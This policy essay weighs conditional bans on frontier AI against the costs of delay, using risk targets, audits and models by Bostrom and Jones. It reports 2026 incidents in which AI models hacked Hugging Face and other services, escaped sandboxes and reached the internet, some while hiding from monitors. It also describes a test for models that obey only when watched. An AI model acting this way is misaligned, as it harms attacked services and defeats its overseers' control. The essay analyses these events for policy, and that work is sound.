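Ball also thought a definition of superintelligence would cover too much. He expects a system by about 2030 that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, speeds up AI research and reasons about law better than any lawyer. Many definitions would include it, though he doubts it would threaten anyone's survival. He predicted that officials would end up allowing the next model and banning the one after that.

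Definitions can leave gaps too. Ball mentioned a company that released genetically engineered mouth bacteria, meant to prevent cavities, without consulting the FDA. The bacteria counted as a probiotic, although users could pass them on by kissing. Similarly, a rule for general-purpose AI might not cover a dangerous system that does only one thing.

### When the rule applies

A developer trains a model, uses it internally and then perhaps releases it. Russell usually asks for proof of safety before release, when most product testing takes place. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, argues that this is too late for some of the worst risks. Thieves could steal an unreleased model, or employees could secretly misuse it. A model with unintended goals could sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers during training.

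Training is also harder to undo than release. A company can withdraw a product from sale, but the trained model stays on its computers, where someone may steal it. METR therefore recommends that companies forecast what a model will be able to do and avoid building one that their safeguards cannot handle.

### One target, four systems

Ord and colleagues' formula gives a way to compare systems under Russell's target. Suppose each developer submits a safety argument that has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. Call the yearly risk of catastrophe if the argument is flawed *q*. Even if the risk is zero when the argument is sound, the developer meets the target only if:

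(1/1,000) × *q* ≤ 1/100,000,000, so *q* ≤ 1/100,000

A regulator would have to ask how dangerous the system could be if its developer had misunderstood it.

AlphaFold would probably pass, because it is easy to believe that its *q* is below one in 100,000. It only predicts protein shapes and takes no actions, so it is hard even to describe how people would lose control of it. Somebody might use its predictions to design a pathogen, but they would still have to make and spread it, and the prediction would be a small part of the work.

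Being narrow would not be enough for AlphaFold to pass, however. Ball pointed out that researchers have trained models with ChatGPT's architecture on genetic sequences, and that such models could simulate the evolution of more virulent viruses. These models are narrower than a chatbot, but their developers might have more trouble meeting the target than a chatbot's developers would.

Years of use provide almost no evidence that a deployed chatbot won't cause extinction, because five years without one only puts the 95% upper limit on its probability at about 45% per year. The developer would have to argue that the model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. This is plausible for a weak model that only answers questions, but much less plausible for the newest models when they can run code and use the internet. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also hacked four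 other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A rule could exempt chatbots already on sale, but they would then stay on sale without having met the target.

If the rule applied to training, a new frontier training run would not meet the target. The developer would have to show that the risk from a model that does not exist yet was low enough, mostly by showing that it could contain whatever the run produced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research. OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes (isolated computing environments), but its agents escaped from some of them in tests that autumn.

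The hardest case is a system that automates AI research. Tegmark compared building one to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a virus more dangerous to study it. He worries that AI could improve itself without people involved to slow it down. Ball answered that people have always used iron to make better iron and computers to make better computers, and that this kind of feedback has never gone out of control. Ball's estimate of the risk from all AI, spread over ten years, comes to one in 100,000 per year. If this one system accounted for all of that risk, *q* would be at the limit. Anyone closer to Tegmark's view would put *q* far above the limit.

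| System | Rule on release | Rule on internal use | Rule on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-folding model | Probably passes | Probably passes | Probably passes |
| Deployed chatbot | Weak models may pass; the newest fail | Same | Already trained, so only its successors are affected |
| New frontier training run | Goes ahead, but the company can't sell the result | Goes ahead, but staff can't use the result | Stopped |
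| Automated AI researcher | Not covered if the company keeps it in-house | Stopped | Stopped |

A rule on release would block chatbots that people want to buy, but it would not cover an automated researcher that its developer kept for internal use. The automated researcher may be more dangerous, and its developer has good reasons not to sell it. A rule on training would cover both systems, but it would stop all work on frontier models.

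### Would controllable tools pass?

Tegmark complained to Ball that many people in Washington think the only choice is between more AI and less. He would let companies keep building controllable tools at full speed.

He is right about his own examples. A self-driving car can kill its passengers and other people on the road, but nobody has explained how it would cause human extinction. Its maker could easily meet a limit on extinction risk, though a limit on road deaths would be harder to meet.

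General-purpose models are harder to classify because the same model can summarise a contract, write malware or direct other models, depending on the instructions and software people give it. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for anticipating misuse of frontier systems are still immature, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their products. A company can hardly prove that its model is a controllable tool before it knows how people will use it.

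The company could make the model more like a tool by cutting its internet access, stopping it from running code or limiting it to one job. Tegmark would welcome that. But many specialised products, such as assistants for lawyers and programmers, are general-purpose models with extra instructions and software. If nobody may train new general-purpose models, the existing ones will limit how much those products can improve.

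Tegmark also cited a measure of human-level AI that he had helped to devise, on which GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. A regulator could exempt every model below a certain score, but the score measures how close a model comes to the full range of human abilities. A model that lost marks for poor long-term memory might still be an excellent hacker.

### Extinction, jobs and everything else

Ball worried less about a regulator that considers only extinction than about what such a regulator would become. He imagined a law under which the Supreme Court votes in public on whether each new frontier model is likely to take over the world. He would not support that law, but its results would not concern him much. He expected the court to vote nine to none in favour of a useful future model, which he called GPT-7.

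Ball then imagined a panel that included union representatives and other interest groups. These members would also ask whether the same model might eliminate jobs or harm the economy, and they might well block it. He argued that democratic politics would push a licensing body toward these broader questions, because a general-purpose technology threatens many established businesses and professions. They could use the regulator as a "cudgel" to prevent changes that benefit everyone else.

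Proposals from people who favour regulation give him some support. *Affirmative safety* suggests example limits for eight kinds of harm:

- one in 100,000 for biological weapons, major cyberattacks, other serious threats to national security, and widespread loss of control;
- one in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens democratic institutions, and for widespread increases in discrimination;
- one in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power, and for an economic shock that society has not prepared for.

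The limits are only illustrations, and they have no time period attached. But a regulator using such a list would judge AI's effect on employment from its first day.

Extinction and job losses call for different treatment, because a developer can try to prevent extinction without making its product less useful, while job losses often come from the product working well. Ball noted that the American economy creates and destroys millions of jobs every year, and a prediction of five million jobs lost to AI over ten years struck him as optimistic by comparison. A limit on job losses that didn't allow for this normal turnover could block almost any successful product.

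Tegmark answered that whether to have safety standards is a separate question from what they should cover. He would start with a single requirement, about overthrowing the government, and Congress could write it narrowly. The FDA, for example, has no power to refuse a drug because it would put a competitor out of business, and in *Union Electric* the Supreme Court held the Environmental Protection Agency to the criteria Congress had listed. A narrow law limits what officials can do, but a later Congress could widen it, and Ball expects that to happen.

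Ball's nine judges would decide whether a model is *likely* to take over the world. Even if they all agreed that it is not, they might still have to refuse it under Russell's target, because an unlikely event can easily have a yearly chance above one in 100 million.

### Rules that keep a number without stopping everything

A regulator can use a numerical limit without making every developer prove that it meets the limit. Koessler and colleagues recommend using a risk threshold, the maximum acceptable risk, to help set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Suppose the government decides that a model may add at most one in 10,000 per year to the chance of a biological attack, and researchers estimate that 20 groups a year would try to use the model for one. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most:

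(1/10,000) ÷ 20 = 1/200,000

Researchers would next estimate which test results correspond to that much help, and which safeguards would offset it. The developer would only have to run the tests and, if the model scored too high, install the safeguards.

This is feasible because whoever sets the threshold makes the difficult estimates once. But if researchers have misjudged how well a test result predicts real attacks, every model that passes may be too dangerous. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds can tempt people to produce artificially low estimates, and they want these thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to define the point at which severe risks become intolerable. They could define it in terms of model capabilities or safeguards instead of risk, and Koessler and colleagues found it unclear whether the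 companies' capability thresholds keep the risk acceptable.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does not tie its capability thresholds to a stated level of risk. The company does not release a model with a "High" level of dangerous ability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. An internal group recommends which safeguards are enough, and OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice.

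Another option is to set two limits, as Britain does for nuclear plants at one in 10,000 and one in a million per year. Developers whose risk fell between them would have to show that they had reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. AI falls between the limits on Ball's estimate, so work could continue while companies kept adding safeguards. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger puts the risk at more than 10% within a decade, which makes the yearly risk at least 100 times the upper limit.

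Relaxing Russell's target by a factor of 10,000 would therefore not help a company that accepted Hubinger's estimate. The two bands mainly help developers who can show that the risk is already modest. In the middle band, a company may also use "reasonably practicable" as an excuse, because it can call any expensive safeguard impractical.

*Affirmative safety* keeps the duty to meet a limit but uses looser limits and describes the evidence in more detail. Its example limit for loss of control, if it applies per year, is 1,000 times looser than Russell's. A safety argument with a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed could meet this limit even if the risk, given a flaw, were 1% per year.

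Developers would submit evidence about a model's behaviour, internal workings and training, along with their security and emergency plans. In one proposed test, researchers build two models that behave identically, one of which follows instructions only when its inputs suggest that someone is watching. The developer has to tell them apart by examining their internal workings. Passing would be impressive evidence against deception, but *Affirmative safety* acknowledges that this kind of research had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. A regulator that insisted on such evidence would therefore stop frontier development. If it accepted weaker evidence instead, it might get the six-thousand-page "proof" that a critic of the idea predicted.

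A rule can also limit the new risk to a fraction of an existing one. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal is that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of accidental death. How strict the limit is depends on which existing risk is chosen. The yearly risk of extinction from asteroids is about one in a billion, so if AI may add only 0.1% to that, the limit is one in a trillion, which is 10,000 times stricter than Russell's.

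Koessler and colleagues suggest limiting how far a system may raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage through cyberattacks. A developer could then compare what attackers achieve with and without the model. But if the baseline includes models already on sale, it rises with each release. If every new model may add 10% to the existing risk, ten releases that all comply with the limit can together multiply the original risk by about 2.6.

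An independent audit does not require a probability. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts with access to confidential information check whether a company's safety claims are true and whether it follows its own policies, the law and good industry practice. They define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible and recommend the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

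Almost any company could pass an audit of modest claims. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and that an audit's conclusion may be misleading within days or weeks because AI systems change constantly. They want audit findings to expire when conditions change, and an official body to audit the auditors. Their proposed audits would also cover social effects such as addiction to AI, so even this lighter approach is broad in scope.

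Ball is one of the paper's many listed authors, which doesn't mean he agrees with all of it. But he and Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, also wrote an article urging Congress to require independent audits of developers' safety claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026). Ball objects to requiring a regulator's approval before a model is released, but he accepts a legal duty to let outsiders check what companies say.

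### The halts of 2026

Frontier AI work or products were halted several times in 2026, and none of the halts was based on a numerical bound. The Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 for some weeks, and the suspension also covered Mythos 5. OpenAI made the other halts itself.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the first of them to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume.

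For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Meanwhile, it strengthened its sandboxes and extended its monitoring, which had not covered every run in which models used tools. The new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Staff are expected to pause any activity that triggers one of the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

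When the company published this account on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. Smaller runs continued, partly to gather evidence that the large one would be safe. OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra* dates the restart of the large run to 28 August. The company had stopped only the work it considered most dangerous, so during the halt it could still do the kind of research that Ball fears a ban would prevent.

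In September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* (Singh) dates the incident to 2 September, probably a slip for 20 September, which is 11 days before training resumed.

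The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI ended the halt after testing and tightening the security of its research system. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack the system, and they found previously unknown flaws in the software, escaped from sandboxes and reached the internet. Engineers fixed the flaws and tightened the restrictions. OpenAI then reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

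That falls well short of claiming that no such route exists. Singh reports that on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Under a target of one in 100 million, OpenAI's evidence would not have been nearly enough to restart training. The pause could end after 11 days because the company was trying to fix particular faults, and engineers could tell when they had fixed them.

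OpenAI has since accepted part of the proponents' case. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September during the second pause, it says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes safety cases as already common in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can be as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries, because new behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

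By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and again before public release. It was training frontier models without live internet access, and it said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet its safety standards. These rules are a self-imposed conditional prohibition, and they cover training, which Russell's usual demand does not. But OpenAI writes the conditions and decides when it has met them, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board.

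### Approval by the government

The reported talks on government approval had produced only voluntary plans by August 2026. Earlier in the year, Tom's Hardware reported early discussions about an executive order to have the government review models before release. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not be able to block their sale. Russell said the talks were heading toward a system like the FDA's, but Sriram Krishnan, the White House's outgoing AI adviser, ruled out formal licensing in July, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

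That month, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government was negotiating voluntary release standards. In August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) described a plan for voluntary review of advanced models.

The exemption would cover cheaper models that anyone can download. Their developers may struggle to afford a safety review, and these models are usually less capable than the most expensive ones. But a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, so an order like the one to Anthropic would come too late.

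## What would a halt cost, and does the cost defeat the demand?

A target that halts frontier AI development could still be the right policy, depending on what people lose by waiting and how much waiting reduces the danger.

### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can allow a system that turns out to be catastrophic, or block one that would have been safe. A stricter standard makes the first error rarer and the second more common, so the right standard depends on how bad each error is. Call the chance of catastrophe *p*, the loss if it happens *L*, and the benefit of a system that works *B*. Allowing the system is the better bet if:

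(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*, so *p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*)

A cut-off of one in 100 million fits this formula only if the loss is about 100 million times the benefit. If the loss is the 8.2 billion people now alive, the benefit can be worth only about 82 lives. The target therefore suits someone who thinks people lose very little by waiting, or that extinction would destroy far more than the present population.

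Critics of the FDA have long complained that it tries so hard to avoid approving harmful drugs that it delays useful ones. If a heart drug would save 10,000 lives a year, two extra years of review mean 20,000 more deaths. When a regulator approves a harmful drug, the victims can be identified and Congress holds hearings. But patients who die during a long review seldom learn that a medicine could have saved them. In the 1970s critics called the delay the "drug lag", because many new medicines reached British patients years before American ones. Congress eventually let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, which made approval much faster without removing the requirement for it.

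In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Ball also argued that AI regulation could become very hard to change after the assumptions behind it are outdated. He said this had happened with the FDA's system. Its trials measure average results in large groups, but he said that cancers differ so much between patients that many need personal treatments.

The parallel with FDA drug approval supports counting the harm done by delay, but extinction, unlike the approval of a bad drug, can't be reversed. Delaying AI could also do much more harm than delaying any one drug.

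### A break-even for people now alive

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent every one of those deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then cost this share of the people now alive:

60,000,000 ÷ 8,200,000,000 ≈ 0.73%

Waiting another year saves lives on balance only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.73 percentage points. Suppose the risk starts at 10% and safety research halves it every year. The first three years of waiting cut the risk by 5, 2.5 and 1.25 points, so each saves lives on balance. The fourth would cut it by only about 0.6 points, which is below the threshold.

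| Launch | Risk at launch | Deaths while waiting | Expected deaths from extinction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10% | 0 | 820 million | 820 million |
| After 3 years | 1.25% | 180 million | about 103 million | about 283 million |
| After 24 years | below 1 in 100 million | 1.44 billion | about 50 | 1.44 billion |

On these assumptions, waiting three years is much better than launching at once, but waiting until the risk falls to one in 100 million is worse than not waiting at all. The result also depends on how quickly research reduces the risk. If research removed only a twentieth of the risk each year, even a 10% risk would fall by only half a percentage point in the first year, which is too little to justify waiting.

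Once the risk at launch is below 0.73%, another year of delay cannot save lives on balance, because even removing the risk entirely would save fewer lives than the delay would lose. That threshold is 730,000 times Russell's target of one in 100 million, but his target is a yearly rate, while the threshold is a risk that people run once. Over a century, his target adds up to one in a million, and the threshold is still 7,300 times higher.

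The length of delay that this calculation justifies also depends heavily on the estimated risk. Eliminating the 0.01% risk that Ball estimates would justify a delay of five days. If developers took 20 years to build superintelligence, as Tegmark would prefer, instead of three, the extra 17 years would mean about a billion lives lost by this count. That delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk by more than 12 percentage points, which Tegmark can easily expect because he puts the risk at over 90%.

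### Smaller benefits and future people

Advanced AI might prevent far fewer deaths. If it prevented one in ten, the threshold would fall to 0.073 percentage points. The threshold would fall to one in 100 million only if AI saved just 82 lives a year.

An estimate of the harm from a halt should also include only the benefits that the halt would delay. Tegmark expects self-driving cars, which his rule would still allow, to soon save over a million lives a year. If narrow tools could deliver most of the medical progress too, a halt on general-purpose systems would cause far fewer than 60 million deaths a year.

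Counting years of life instead of deaths lowers the threshold if AI's medical benefits are modest. Most people who die in a given year are old. Suppose AI would give each of them ten more years, and eventually do the same for everyone else. Extinction would take those ten years from everybody, along with the 40 or so that the average person can already expect:

(60,000,000 × 10) ÷ (8,200,000,000 × 50) ≈ 0.15%

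If AI ended ageing altogether, someone who died just before it arrived would lose centuries of life, and so would someone who died in a failed launch. The threshold would then return to about 0.73%.

Counting future generations changes the answer much more. The physicist Adrian Kent's assumptions about how long humanity could last imply 10^17 future lives. If each counts as much as a life today, a year's delay is justified despite its 60 million deaths whenever it cuts the risk of extinction by more than one in 1.7 billion. By that standard, Russell's target is too lenient.

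*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* traces this case for delay to Nick Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste* and rejects it. It questions why AI should need a different framework from the one people use for housing, medicine or war. But even someone who gives future people full weight may not want to wait for Russell's target, because humanity could go extinct from other causes in the meantime. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) compared the danger of launching AI with the dangers it might remove. In such a model, waiting is roughly worthwhile as long as each year of delay reduces the risk from AI by more than the yearly chance of extinction from everything else. If wars and engineered diseases have a one in 10,000 chance of causing extinction each year, and AI would end that danger, people should stop waiting once research lowers the risk from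 AI by less than 0.01 percentage points a year.

If the only other danger were asteroids, at about one in a billion per year, people could wait far longer before developing AI. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warned that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take larger risks.

### Bostrom's surgery

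Bostrom, a philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* drew wide attention to the danger in 2014, has since worked out the case for people now alive in detail. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, people could expect about 1,400 more years. In a choice between launching now and never launching, a launch with a chance *x* of killing everyone raises life expectancy if:

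(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 97%

If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. But Russell and Tegmark want developers to wait until AI is safe, so Bostrom's models of delay are more relevant to their proposals. In the simplest of them, the best time to wait is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk of extinction if the launch happens today, and *r* is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one. If the risk starts at 10% and research removes a fifth of it each year, the formula gives a wait of about five weeks. If it starts at 50%, the wait is about seven years. In both cases the risk at launch is still nearly 10%.

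The five-week answer depends heavily on Bostrom's death rate. He assumed a constant rate of 2.5% a year, which gives people 40 more years to live on average. But only about 0.73% of people now die each year, because the world's population is fairly young. With 0.73% in the formula, the wait rises from five weeks to about five and a half years. Bostrom's rate makes more sense for a wait of several decades, during which most of today's population would grow old, but it more than triples the number of deaths expected during a short wait.

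In his more elaborate models, valuing distant years less usually lengthens the wait, as does assuming that people dislike gambling with their lives. Expecting life after superintelligence to be much better shortens it. He also assumes that safety research goes fastest once developers have the finished system to study. He therefore recommends a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until they have that system and then, in many cases, pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

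That advice fits a rule on release much better than a rule on training, which would prevent developers from reaching the stage where Bostrom thinks a pause does the most good. In one version, developers test the finished system repeatedly, launching early if it passes and waiting if it fails. This resembles a conditional prohibition, although his condition would allow far more risk than Russell's. Bostrom thinks a rule permitting AI once it meets safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but he doubts that anyone can write sensible criteria precisely enough.

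Commenters on the forum LessWrong raised several objections to *Optimal timing for superintelligence*. One asked why Bostrom treated medical progress without superintelligence as a side case, when it might save many of the same people. Bostrom agreed that such progress would justify a longer wait, but said that research on ageing had been slow so far. Another commenter pointed out that some outcomes are worse than death, and that a few people who controlled a superintelligent system might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Counting that possibility would lower the risk worth accepting.

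Bostrom also told his critics that he was working out one moral view and would not endorse it as the whole truth. He does not claim that his paper supports any particular policy.

### Jones's trade-off between wealth and survival

Economists approach the question by asking how much risk of death people accept in return for money. Charles Jones (2023), an economist at Stanford, in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposed that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year and also creates a yearly chance *δ* of extinction. Society should keep using it as long as:

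10% > *δ* × *v*

*v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average spending. Americans behave as if a year of life is worth about $250,000, and they spend about $40,000 per person a year, so *v* is about six. At today's incomes, Jones's model therefore allows a risk of up to 1.7% a year. That limit is about 1.7 million times looser than Russell's target, which is also a yearly rate.

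As people get richer, *v* rises, because extra money does less for them while they have more to lose by dying. At some point the growth is no longer worth the danger. How soon this happens depends on risk aversion, which Jones measures by how quickly the value of extra spending falls as people spend more. At a yearly risk of 1% and a risk aversion of one, society uses AI for 40 years, multiplies its income by 55 and accepts a one in three chance of extinction. At a risk aversion of two, it stops after four and a half years. If the yearly risk is 2%, it never starts.

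Jones also worked out the largest one-off risk worth taking to adopt AI:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At the higher levels of risk aversion, even unlimited wealth hardly raises the limit, because money can improve a person's life only so much. Longer life raises it a great deal, because people can weigh extra years directly against the risk of dying. In the model, halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

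Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the limit. If AI brings unlimited wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, the limit at a risk aversion of three falls from 2.6% to 0.9%, and it approaches zero as the weight on the future grows. This case is the only part of the model that could support a target as strict as Russell's. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises from 27% to 91%, because all later generations would also live longer.

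Jones called his yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up", and he did not mean the results as policy advice. His model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equally bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, so they should accept less risk than the table shows.

Jones's model also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to include pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in his code, and some pauses were worthwhile in the corrected version. So even if a 4% risk is acceptable by Jones's table at a risk aversion of two, a developer might still do better to wait a year and face 2%.

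Neither Bostrom's calculations nor Jones's show that developers should go ahead today. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger estimates a risk of over 10%, which is too high in Jones's model with a risk aversion of two or three, unless AI also lengthens life considerably. But the models count strongly against waiting for the risk to fall to one in 100 million if AI would bring large medical benefits and future generations receive little weight.

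### Consent

A surgeon needs the patient's consent. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), a reply to Bostrom, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks that most people, if asked whether they would accept even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in exchange for a thousand-year life, would find the question absurd. Jan Kulveit similarly argued on LessWrong that Bostrom's analogy leaves the decision about surgery to a planner instead of the patient.

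Häggström admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a blanket prohibition. He asks instead for consent from a solid majority of the world's population. Like the Statement on Superintelligence's demand for public support, this condition sets no limit on the risk. A majority could accept a risk of one in 1,000 or refuse a risk of one in a billion.

Consent is especially important because people's interests differ. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch. Jones likewise expects poor people to accept more risk for a higher standard of living. Most of the engineers and officials who would decide are neither poor nor close to death.

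A critic of the halt can reply that patients who die waiting for a cure did not consent to the delay either. Most moral traditions treat exposing people to a new danger as worse than failing to rescue them from an old one, which favours Häggström. But few people would let millions die to spare everyone else a risk of one in 100 million.

### If only some countries stop

All these calculations assume that a halt stops the dangerous work everywhere. If one country stops and another continues, the halt may only change who launches first. Suppose the leading developer would launch with a 10% risk, and a less careful rival would launch a year later with a 12% risk. If the leader stops, the world waits an extra year and faces the higher risk.

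Ball told Tegmark that slowing down while others continue would be "a really big cost", because he considers AI development a national security priority. Bostrom lists several ways the work could continue during a halt. Companies might move to less cooperative countries, or governments might exempt their armed forces and shift the research into secret military projects. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving, so that AI would advance very suddenly once the halt ended.

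Tegmark answers that there are two races. In one, countries compete for economic and military power, and he thinks they can win it with tools they control. In the other, which he calls a "suicide race", they compete to release a superintelligence that nobody can control. He argues that China's leaders would never let a company build something that might overthrow them. As evidence, he says that Elon Musk warned senior Chinese officials of this in spring 2023, and that China brought in its first AI regulations within a month. But China had published the draft of those rules in April, before Musk visited Beijing at the end of May, and it had already regulated recommendation algorithms in 2022.

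Even without that story, presumably no government wants to lose power to a machine. This gives rival countries a common interest in preventing it, and arms control treaties have relied on common interests before. But a government might still build a dangerous system because it wrongly believes it can control the system. Officials who share Ball's estimate of 0.01% would see little reason to stop. A government that fears falling behind may also accept a risk it would refuse if it were ahead. And a government that refuses to accept a 10% chance of being overthrown might not agree to wait until the chance falls to one in 100 million.

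An agreement would need inspections, such as those in the treaty that Scher drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bostrom thinks a tightly enforced worldwide prohibition could become permanent, because development could not continue in any country, and the enforcement agency might become oppressive. With weak enforcement, the countries least willing to cooperate would carry on. He sees more promise in a limited deal, in which the United States and China suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle. That could give researchers more time to work on safety, but development could resume after the moratorium with the target still unmet.

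A company with a lead over its competitors could also pause alone. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new agency and ends when a rival catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, so such a pause would be short.

### Who would hold the licence?

Ball fears tyranny more than losing a race to China. If governments ban superintelligence but license one group to study it, he expects a monopoly or even a worldwide cartel. In the future he fears most, a few people control the most powerful technology, a middle class lives off legal privileges, and everyone else has very little power. He thinks licensing makes that outcome substantially more likely.

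He also told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that regulation tends to lock in whatever arrangement exists when legislators write it. He said open-source AI, which anyone can download and change, was a plausible way to prevent an imbalance of power between AI companies and everyone else. A rule that requires an expensive safety case would be hardest on open-source projects, since many have no company to pay for one.

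Proponents can answer that power may become just as concentrated without a licence. Only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, and Tegmark reported that some signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence signed because they feared that a small group in San Francisco would gain unprecedented power. A complete halt would also create no monopoly, because nobody would be allowed to build the system, so Ball's objection applies mainly once governments make exceptions.

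If the prohibition is truly conditional, governments would eventually have to create a monopoly, because the first developer to meet the target would have the only lawful superintelligence. Tegmark counts on companies to invest in safety for the profits of being first, so he would need to explain how governments could preserve that reward without creating the monopoly Ball fears.
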